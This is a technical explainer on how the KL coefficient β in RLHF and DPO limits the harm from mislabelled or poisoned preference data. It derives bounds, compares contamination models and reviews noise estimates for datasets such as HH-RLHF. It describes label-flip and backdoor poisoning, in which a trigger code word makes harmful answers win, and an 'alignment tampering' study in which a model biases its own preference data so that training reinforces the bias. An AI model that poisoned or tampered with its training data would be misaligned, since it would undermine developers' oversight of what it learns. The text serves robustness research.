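# How the KL coefficient β in RLHF affects robustness to contaminated preference data

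## What the KL penalty does in preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) methods train a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. This training follows pretraining and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The standard version penalizes the model for moving away from its state before preference training, and the KL coefficient, β, sets the weight of that penalty. Preference data contain errors because annotators make mistakes, and an attacker may also plant bad pairs on purpose. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, which might limit the harm from such data. Whether it does depends on how β changes the trained model, and this effect can be derived exactly for training that reaches its optimum.

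### From preference pairs to a reward

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. To turn such labels into something a model can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the chance of preferring one response over another depend on the gap between their scores:

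$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have the same reward, each is preferred 50% of the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

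A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. It is often the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. If somebody has swapped the two responses in a pair, minimising this loss raises the score of the worse response relative to the better one, because nothing in the formula distinguishes that pair from a correct one.

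### The objective and its exact optimum

The next step trains the language model to earn a high reward. In this setting the model is called a policy, $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The model before preference training is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

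averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's own responses. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In practice engineers usually subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward of each sampled response and give the result to a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

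Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and a policy trained only to maximise reward tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the policy maximising a "safety reward" would refuse to answer anything.

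The objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The reward term then folds into the denominator of the logarithm, and what remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments coincide, so that distribution is the optimum:

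$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy reweights each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and β sets how steep that growth is.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the second has a reward higher by 1 but a probability of only 10% under the reference policy. The optimal policy gives the second response a probability of 10.9% at β = 10, 23% at β = 1, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. In general, a very large β keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy. A β near zero puts almost all the probability on the response with the highest reward, however small its lead and however unlikely it was under the reference policy, as long as its probability there was not exactly zero. *Policy Teaching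 via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) notes that the optimal policies are deterministic when β is zero.

Reward and β appear in the formula only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### A penalty and a hard limit

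Maximising reward with a KL penalty yields the same family of policies as maximising reward subject to a limit τ on KL divergence. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, state this equivalence for RLHF and regard it as standard. They write out the proof only for a related method, Nash learning from human feedback, and note that the RLHF case is analogous and slightly simpler.

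The best policy under a KL penalty is also the best policy under some limit on KL divergence. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the best policy under the penalty, and let τ be its KL divergence from the reference policy. Any other policy within τ of the reference has a penalty no larger than that of $\pi_\beta$. If it also earned more reward, it would beat $\pi_\beta$ on the penalised objective, which is a contradiction. So $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy within the limit τ. Conversely, if we start from a limit, the matching β is its Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises per extra nat of divergence allowed.

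The β that matches a given τ depends on the reward, so contaminated data can change it. In the example above, with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, the optimal policy is 0.07 nats from the reference policy. If contaminated labels inflate the gap to 3, the optimal policy at the same β is 1.0 nats away, whereas a hard limit would still keep it within 0.07 nats. The penalty and the hard limit give the same set of policies, but tuning β on clean data does not guarantee the same distance from the reference policy when the data is contaminated.

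### Where β sits in DPO

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The derivation runs the closed-form optimum backwards:

1. Take logarithms of the optimum and solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$.
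2. Subtract the reward of one response from that of another. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels.
3. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of a human preference now depends only on the policy and the reference policy.
4. Fit the policy $\pi_\theta$ by maximum likelihood, as one would have fitted the reward model.

The result is the DPO loss for one pair,

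$$-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = A(y_w) - A(y_l), \qquad A(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $A(y)$ is the log-ratio of a single response and Δ is the log-ratio margin: how much more the trained policy favours the preferred response than the reference policy does. No separate KL term appears anywhere. β enters only as the multiplier on Δ, and it acts as an exchange rate between the strength of a preference and the size of the margin that expresses it. If 75% of annotators prefer one response, setting the loss's average slope to zero gives an optimal margin of $\log(0.75/0.25)/\beta$. That is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.2 nats at β = 0.5.

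DPO and two-stage RLHF arrive at the same policy if they use the same comparisons and the same β, and the policy can represent any distribution. Gölz and colleagues show that this holds even when annotators disagree. Real training stops before the optimum, so the result also depends on how β affects learning speed. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it slows learning and does not reliably move the policy further from the reference policy.

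### Other names for β

Papers use different symbols for the KL coefficient. Xiong and colleagues write η. Gölz and colleagues write λ and use β for how sharply annotators' choices follow their true utilities, so their results about large β are not about the KL penalty. Kruzhilov uses λ for the KL weight in the RLHF objective and defines the DPO coefficient as λ divided by the annotators' noise scale. That scale is 1 under the usual convention, which makes the two coefficients equal. Nika and colleagues use β for the KL coefficient, which they call the "regularization temperature", but write μ for the reference policy and λ for a different penalty.

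Some theoretical work uses 1/β as its parameter, so a large value means a weak penalty. A few papers call β "alignment strength", which is easy to misread because a larger β makes the model follow the preference data less.

### Values in published recipes

The common choice of β for ordinary DPO is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used this value by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which describes a family of large language models, also gives 0.1.

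Other recipes list β = 5 for length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens (word fragments) before applying β. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, uses this setting, as does *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) when fine-tuning an earlier model of the family. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, lists 5 for seven of eight open models and 0.5 for the smallest OLMo model. If both responses in a pair have $L$ tokens, the length-normalised loss is identical to the ordinary one with β/L in place of β. A β of 5 is therefore equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 at 50 tokens and 0.01 at 500 tokens, so for answers of normal length it gives a weaker penalty than an ordinary β of 0.1.

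Values of β for PPO are on yet another scale, because the penalty is weighed against a reward whose size the engineers choose. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports coefficients between 0.03 and 0.1 for PPO with rewards based on an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Much smaller values have worked too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. Their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the starting model, which kept the penalty to about 0.1 points of reward or less. A reward difference of 0.1 shifts a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%.

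In that case, the reward was on the Bradley-Terry scale, so the closed-form optimum can be calculated directly. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of just 0.01 multiplies a response's relative odds by about 22,000. Training is unlikely to have come close to such a policy. The model probably stayed near its starting point because training ended, with little effect from β.

### Reasoning models

Training recipes for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, now often omit the KL penalty. Most use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each against the group's average. *Olmo 3* follows common practice in dropping the penalty from its reinforcement learning stage, although *2 OLMo 2 Furious* kept it eleven months earlier. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) also omits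 it, citing recent practice.

Some papers drop the KL penalty, for different reasons. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero on the grounds that the penalty stabilises ordinary RLHF but hinders the search for new reasoning strategies. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the reference model did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

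Not all recent work drops the KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it and reports that the best strength differs by domain, with a weak penalty or none sometimes better for mathematics. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the term collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its error grew as training went on. The penalty there measured distance from a recent snapshot of the policy being trained, so the result is evidence that a KL term can stabilize training, but not that the original model is a good reference.

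This trend has limited bearing on contaminated preferences, because there is no human label to flip when a program checks the answers. Preference pairs enter at other points in training. The Olmo 3 reasoning models, for example, go through a DPO stage, which has its own β, before reinforcement learning starts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning and general tasks in a single training stage, where a reward model still scores the general ones.

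The KL penalty restrains all the changes that training makes to a model, including the ones developers want. *Antislop* (2025) shows this with uncorrupted data. It used DPO to train gemma-3-12b, a 12-billion-parameter model, to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases, at β values from 0.01 to 1.0. At a β of 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but the training suppressed only 74.7% of the banned items. Another method trained on the same data suppressed 94.4% with equally little loss of quality. At lower values of β, the DPO-trained model's writing became markedly worse.

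The closed-form optimum explains why to expect this trade-off. It depends on the learned reward and the reference policy, and has no term for whether a label was correct. A larger β therefore reduces what the model learns from both correct and corrupted pairs. Whether that helps depends on whether the harm it prevents from the corrupted pairs outweighs the learning it loses from the correct ones.

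## Models of contaminated preference data

A misclick and a pair planted by an attacker can look identical in a dataset, since both mark the worse response as preferred, but they do different damage. Misclicks are spread across all topics, where correct labels outnumber them, while an attacker can target a single behaviour with every bad pair. Theorists therefore start from a contamination model, which specifies who or what alters the data and by how much. The table gives the main models, with examples for a dataset of $n$ = 10,000 pairs. The true reward is $r^*$, and the contamination rate ε is the fraction of bad pairs.

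| Model | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | Each pair comes from $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$, where $P$ is clean and $Q$ is anything | One pair in ten, at random, comes from a careless contractor |
| Strong contamination | An adversary inspects all $n$ pairs and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them | An insider replaces the 1,000 pairs that best teach refusal |
| Random flips | Each label flips independently with probability ε | Annotators misclick on 10% of pairs |
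| Gap-dependent flips | The label is correct with probability $\sigma\big((r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l))/\omega\big)$ | At ω = 1, annotators err on 45% of pairs with a reward gap of 0.2 and on 5% with a gap of 3 |
| Flip budget | An attacker chooses at most $K$ pairs and swaps their labels | 100 chosen flips, all favouring one brand |
| Added pairs | An attacker appends $m$ new pairs, so $\varepsilon = m/(n+m)$ | 100 invented pairs, about 1% of the total |
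| Backdoor | The corrupted pairs all have a trigger $t$ in the prompt | Harmful answers win whenever the prompt contains a code word |
| Poor responses, correct labels | Both responses are bad, but $r^*(y_w) > r^*(y_l)$ | Two dangerous answers, with the vaguer one preferred |

### How the models differ

In Huber's mixture (1964), bad pairs occur at random, so the clean pairs are still a fair sample. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) restricts the contaminating distribution $Q$ to pairs with swapped labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) uses a broader $Q$ that also covers poor prompts and poor responses.

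An adversary who reads the data first is harder to resist, because they can remove the pairs that matter most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapt this model to reinforcement learning in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*. Their adversary knows the algorithm and can rewrite what happens in a fraction ε of training episodes. They prove that for any algorithm, there is a problem on which this adversary can keep the learned policy worse than the best policy by an amount proportional to ε, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two environments and shows that no single policy does well in both. The adversary can make either environment look like the other, so the learner cannot tell which one it is in.

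Papers do not use the names of contamination models consistently. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) uses "Huber" for an adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of the data arbitrarily, which is a stronger model than standard Huber contamination.

Random flips are a special case of Huber's mixture, and a flip budget is strong contamination with ε = K/n in which the adversary can only swap labels. This restriction matters because, as Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, an attacker who flips labels has to work with the comparisons already in the dataset, whereas one who adds pairs can also write the prompts and responses.

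Gap-dependent flips look like the most realistic kind of human error, and they may be the least harmful. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) and *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) both define them with the formula in the table. At ω = 1 that formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the usual reward-model loss is based on, so a reward model fitted with that loss recovers the true reward given enough data. At any other ω it learns $r^*/\omega$, which has the right order but the wrong scale. In the closed-form optimum, this has the same effect as multiplying β by ω. Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can therefore mislead training to very different degrees.

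Flips can also be asymmetric. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give the example of an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answer over an older model's. They argue that asymmetric noise is equivalent to symmetric noise, because randomly shuffling which response comes first evens out the two error rates. If 80% of pairs have the better response first, and annotators err on none of those but on half of the rest, shuffling gives a 10% error rate in both positions. Shuffling works when errors depend only on position. But the annotator who favours GPT-4 errs on exactly the pairs where GPT-4's answer was worse, and those pairs are still mislabelled after shuffling. A reward model trained on these labels can still learn to favour GPT-4.

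Poor responses with correct labels are a separate problem because there is no label error to fix. Fujisawa and colleagues exclude this case, citing an earlier proof that ordinary DPO is robust to it. However, the label on such a pair only identifies the less bad of two bad answers, and training on it makes that answer more likely relative to the other.

### What robust statistics contributes

Robust statistics studies how far bad data can move an estimate. In the example below, five measurements are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a sixth may be wrong. The last column gives the average of only the values within 4 of the median.

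| Sixth value | Mean | Median | Average near the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 600 | 105 | 6.5 | 6 |

The influence function puts this into a formula. For an estimator $T$ and a bad value $z$, it is the rate at which the estimate moves as a little contamination at $z$ enters the data:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\, T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\,\delta_z\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

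where $\delta_z$ is a distribution with all its mass at $z$. For the mean μ, the estimate under contamination is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon z$, so the influence is $z - \mu$ and grows without limit. The median has bounded influence: a value of 600 moves it exactly as far as a value of 9 does. The rule in the last column goes further, because its influence falls back to zero once the bad value is far enough out. Statisticians call this the redescending property.

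Influence describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do that to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is one half. Adding four values of 600 to the original five gives a median of 8, and adding a fifth raises it to 304.

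Fujisawa and colleagues apply the influence function to preference training, with the model's parameters as the estimate and flipped pairs as the bad data. An extreme outlier in this setting is a pair whose label contradicts a strong preference of the model. DPO's gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where Δ is the log-ratio margin, and this weight levels off at 1 as Δ becomes very negative. Like the median, DPO therefore bounds the influence of outliers but never returns it to zero, and the flipped pairs that the model finds least plausible have the most influence. Fujisawa and colleagues designed their own loss, Hölder-DPO, to be redescending, which means that the influence of extreme outliers returns to zero. None of the five existing losses they examined has this property. A redescending loss could also discount correct labels that contradict a confident but mistaken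 model, since these look like outliers too.

The breakdown point applies less directly to preference labels, because a flipped label can only reverse a preference and cannot take an extreme value. For random flips the natural limit is 50%, where labels carry no information. Im and Li prove that in their setting the expected error rate on new pairs at that limit is exactly one half. A targeted attacker can reverse the majority preference on one topic with far fewer flips. If 150 of the 10,000 pairs concern that topic and all agree on the right answer, flipping 76 of them gives the wrong answer a majority, which contaminates 0.76% of the dataset.

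### Three meanings of robustness

Papers call a method robust on the strength of three different measurements:

- **Distance from the clean-data policy.** Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, bound the KL divergence between the policy that their method learns from attacked data and the policy that ordinary DPO would learn from clean data. The bound covers every possible set of at most $K$ flips.
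- **Loss of true reward.** Mandal and colleagues measure how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best policy would.
- **The attacker's success.** In the earlier attack paper by Yang and colleagues, the attacker wins if the trained policy ends up within a set tolerance of a target policy that the attacker chose.

A method can do very well on one of these and badly on another. In the extreme case, an infinite β keeps the policy fixed at the reference. On the earlier two-response prompt, this frozen policy gives the better response 10% of the time regardless of the labels. An attacker who wants more of the worse response gains nothing, so the defence is perfect by the third measure. But the policy also learns nothing from clean data. Clean training at β = 0.1 would make the better response almost certain, so the frozen policy forgoes about 0.9 of the 1 unit of reward that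 separates the two responses.

The result on the first measure depends on which clean-trained policy is the baseline. The frozen policy is at distance zero from the policy trained on clean data at the same infinite β, but 6.7 nats from the one trained on clean data at β = 0.1. Showing only that an attack becomes less successful as β rises therefore doesn't establish that the model is better protected in any useful sense, because training less would have the same effect.

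### How noisy real datasets are

The most quoted noise figure in this field is "over 25%" for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd workers' choices between two assistant replies, with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two studies reached this figure by different methods, both using reward models as judges.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. They scored each pair by subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's and averaging the difference across the models. For about 25% of training pairs, the average favored the rejected response, even though the models had trained on the opposite label. The researchers then had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. It agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 lowest-scoring pairs, 54.4% of those near zero, and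 95.6% of the 500 highest-scoring pairs.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight reward models from outside the dataset to check the human labels. On 7.1% of pairs, none of the eight agreed with the human label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did. Together, these pairs made up 39% of the harmlessness data and 21% of the helpfulness data.

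Yeh and colleagues then asked three people to relabel 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Where all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, 64% of cases were plain mistakes. Even if that share held for every pair in the 7.1% group, those mistakes would make up only about 4.5% of the dataset. The larger low-agreement group must also contain mistakes, but among its harmlessness pairs, the annotators often judged both responses bad. Other pairs depended on taste, or on how much weight to give helpfulness against harmlessness. So about a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels get little support from other judges, but outright errors are probably much rarer.

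Fujisawa and colleagues arrived at 25% by a third method, using an estimate produced by training with their loss. This adds less confirmation than it seems to. In a test on film reviews where they had flipped 40% of the labels, the estimate ranged from 24% to 44% depending on one tuning constant, and it was 24% at the default they used throughout. In another test, on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, the estimate was nearly exact.

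The error rate in preference labels can also be estimated from how often people agree. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. If every pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 24.5%, not 37%. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers implies about 16%. Gao and colleagues collect published figures for several other datasets, including 19–37% for people judging answers in MT-Bench.

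The main weakness of these models is their assumption that each pair has one right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of pairs, leaving aside those with only ties or slight preferences. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test on 209 pairs that allowed ties. Trained experts and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a difference and the other did not. A dataset that forces a choice records such pairs as firm preferences.

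Pairs of similar responses may also explain part of HH-RLHF's reputation for noisy labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that as more labels were flipped, reward models trained on HH-RLHF reached 50–50 predictions sooner than those trained on most other datasets, and suggests that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with. But HH-RLHF also has many more near-identical response pairs than UltraFeedback, another common dataset, and such pairs would push a reward model's predictions toward 50–50 even if every label were correct.

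Human inconsistency can also be systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that it leaned in particular directions in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These errors do not average out as the dataset grows, so the random-flip model understates their effect.

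### When the model's own responses bias the data

Preference datasets often consist of responses from the model that developers are about to train. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that this can contaminate the data even when no label is wrong. They define alignment tampering as a model influencing its own preference data so that RLHF reinforces an unwanted behaviour. It can happen when a model's better answers also carry some bias. Annotators prefer those answers for their quality, but the label does not record the reason, so training rewards the bias too.

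In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its good answers mentioned "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. Training on these pairs with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

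Even in a version without a trigger phrase, picking the highest-reward answer out of 16 raised the bias rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. This increase depended on the link between bias and quality, and the bias did not grow when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good. Training other models, which had no such link, on the tampered preferences raised the rate less, from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

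The KL penalty is poorly suited to alignment tampering because the reference policy is itself the source of the bias. A very large β would keep the trained model near the original 19.4%, well below 100%, but would not push it any lower. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a link.

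## Theory of the exact optimum: how errors in the reward reach the policy

Contaminated labels change the reward that training fits, which shifts the optimal policy. The closed-form optimum gives the exact size of this shift, so we can calculate how much a larger β protects the policy and what is lost in exchange. The calculations below assume that training reaches the optimum and that training on clean labels would recover the true reward $r^*$. They also apply to DPO, which has the same optimum as two-stage RLHF.

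### How a reward error changes the policy

Suppose contamination turns the learned reward from $r^*$ into $r^* + \delta$, where $\delta(x,y)$ is the error on each response. Putting both rewards into the closed form and dividing one policy by the other gives

$$\tilde\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi^*(y|x)\,\exp\big(\delta(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[\exp\big(\delta(x,y')/\beta\big)\big]}$$

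where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for clean data and $\tilde\pi$ the one for contaminated data. Each response's probability is multiplied by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one again. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the optimum as a generalised Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. On that reading, contamination adds some false evidence to the true evidence, and β discounts both equally.

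When we compare two responses to the same prompt, the denominator cancels, and their odds change by a factor of $\exp((\delta_1 - \delta_2)/\beta)$. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, uses this kind of odds formula to explain reward hacking. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and the learned reward ranks them wrongly, the worse one is more likely under the optimal policy.

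*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every response to a prompt does not change the policy. The relevant size is therefore the range $R$, the largest δ minus the smallest among responses to one prompt. No response's probability can change by more than a factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$. For $R = 1$, that factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, 2.7 at β = 1 and 1.1 at β = 10. In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove the same limit in the form $\exp(2\Delta/\beta)$ for errors of at most Δ in either direction. They use it to bound how much a model's answers reveal about any one person's data (differential privacy).

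The KL divergence between the two policies has a limit as well:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \le \frac{R^2}{8\beta^2}$$

The bound follows from introducing the error gradually. Let $\pi_s$ be the clean policy reweighted by $\exp(s\delta)$, so that $s = 0$ gives $\pi^*$ and $s = 1/\beta$ gives $\tilde\pi$. As $s$ grows, the divergence from $\pi^*$ rises at a rate of $s$ times the variance of $\delta$ under $\pi_s$. If $\delta$ has range $R$, this variance is at most $R^2/4$. Integrating $sR^2/4$ from 0 to $1/\beta$ gives the bound $R^2/(8\beta^2)$, so doubling $\beta$ cuts the bound to a quarter.

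A very small reward error $\delta(x,y)$ changes the probability of a response by $\pi^*(y|x)\,(\delta(x,y) - \bar\delta)/\beta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average error under the clean policy $\pi^*$. This change is the policy's counterpart of the influence function, and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) includes a lemma on the same sensitivity. A larger β divides the influence of contamination by a constant, but an outlier with a larger δ still has more influence than one with a smaller δ. Unlike Hölder-DPO, the KL penalty is not redescending, meaning that it does not reduce the influence of extreme outliers toward zero.

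### The trade-off in true reward

A policy frozen at the reference would also pass this closeness test, so the final criterion is the contaminated policy's true reward, compared with that of some policy $\pi_c$ that one would like to match.

The penalised objective under the true reward is $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that any policy's shortfall in this objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. The trade-off follows in three steps.

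1. By the identity, the contaminated policy's shortfall is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is at most $R^2/(8\beta)$.
2. No policy has a higher $J$ than $\pi^*$, so $J(\pi_c) - J(\tilde\pi)$ is at most $R^2/(8\beta)$ too.
3. Writing out both objectives, moving the comparison policy's penalty to the other side and dropping the contaminated policy's own penalty (which could only tighten the bound) leaves

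$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r^*] \;\le\; \frac{R^2}{8\beta} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The term $R^2/(8\beta)$ accounts for the loss from contamination and shrinks as β grows. The other term accounts for the loss from the penalty itself and grows with both β and the comparison policy's distance $K$ from the reference. The sum is smallest at $\beta = R/\sqrt{8K}$, where it equals $R\sqrt{K/2}$. If $R = 1$ and $K = 0.5$, the best β is 0.5 and the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.5.

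Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, find the same dependence in a different setting. Their learner improves its policy while acting, and its reward error arises because its family of reward functions is too simple to contain the true one. The resulting loss per round is proportional to the squared error divided by β. But they measure performance by the penalised objective, not plain reward, so their result has no term for the reward lost to the penalty and, read alone, would seem to favour making β as large as possible.

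The full bound is much less favourable to the penalty. With β near zero, the policy picks the response with the highest contaminated reward. An error of range $R$ cannot reverse a true gap larger than $R$, so that response's true reward is at most $R$ below that of any other. The bound at its best β, $R\sqrt{K/2}$, is smaller than $R$ only if $K$ is below 2.

Two nats is a short distance from the reference policy. A policy that samples only from the best 13.5% of the reference policy's responses, keeping their relative probabilities, is already that far away. The policies that Bai and colleagues trained went as far as 100 nats. For a comparison policy at that distance, the smallest value of the bound is about $7R$, seven times the bound with almost no penalty. Because this is an upper bound, the penalty may still help, but knowing only the range of the error is not enough to justify one unless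 the aim is a policy very close to the reference.

### Errors on responses the reference policy rarely gives

A stronger case for the KL penalty depends on where the errors are, which the range does not capture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a "reliable domain" outside which optimising the learned reward is unsafe. If that domain is roughly the set of responses that the reference policy gives, the KL penalty discourages the policy from leaving it.

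Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, make this precise by treating penalised training as a game against an opponent who alters the reward. In the notation used here, the opponent may choose any error δ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(\delta(x,y)/\beta)\big] \le 1$$

For every such error, a policy's true reward is at least its learned reward minus its KL penalty. The condition allows larger overstatements of reward for rare responses than for likely ones. The reward of a response with reference probability $p$ can be overstated by at most $\beta\log(1/p)$. At β = 1, this limit is 0.7 for a response with probability one half and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million response.

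Brekelmans and colleagues also trained policies in a small grid world, where an agent earned 5 points for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. The policy with the strongest penalty could withstand the largest changes in reward but had a lower value on the penalised objective. Their worst-case opponent lowers the reward for actions that training has made more likely and raises it for the others, until the agent is indifferent between them.

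Their condition leads to a sharper version of the trade-off. Any δ meets the condition once the constant $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(\delta/\beta)]$ is subtracted from it, and constants don't affect the policy. Comparing the contaminated policy with $\pi_c$ as before then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r^*] \;\le\; \beta K + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[\delta]$$

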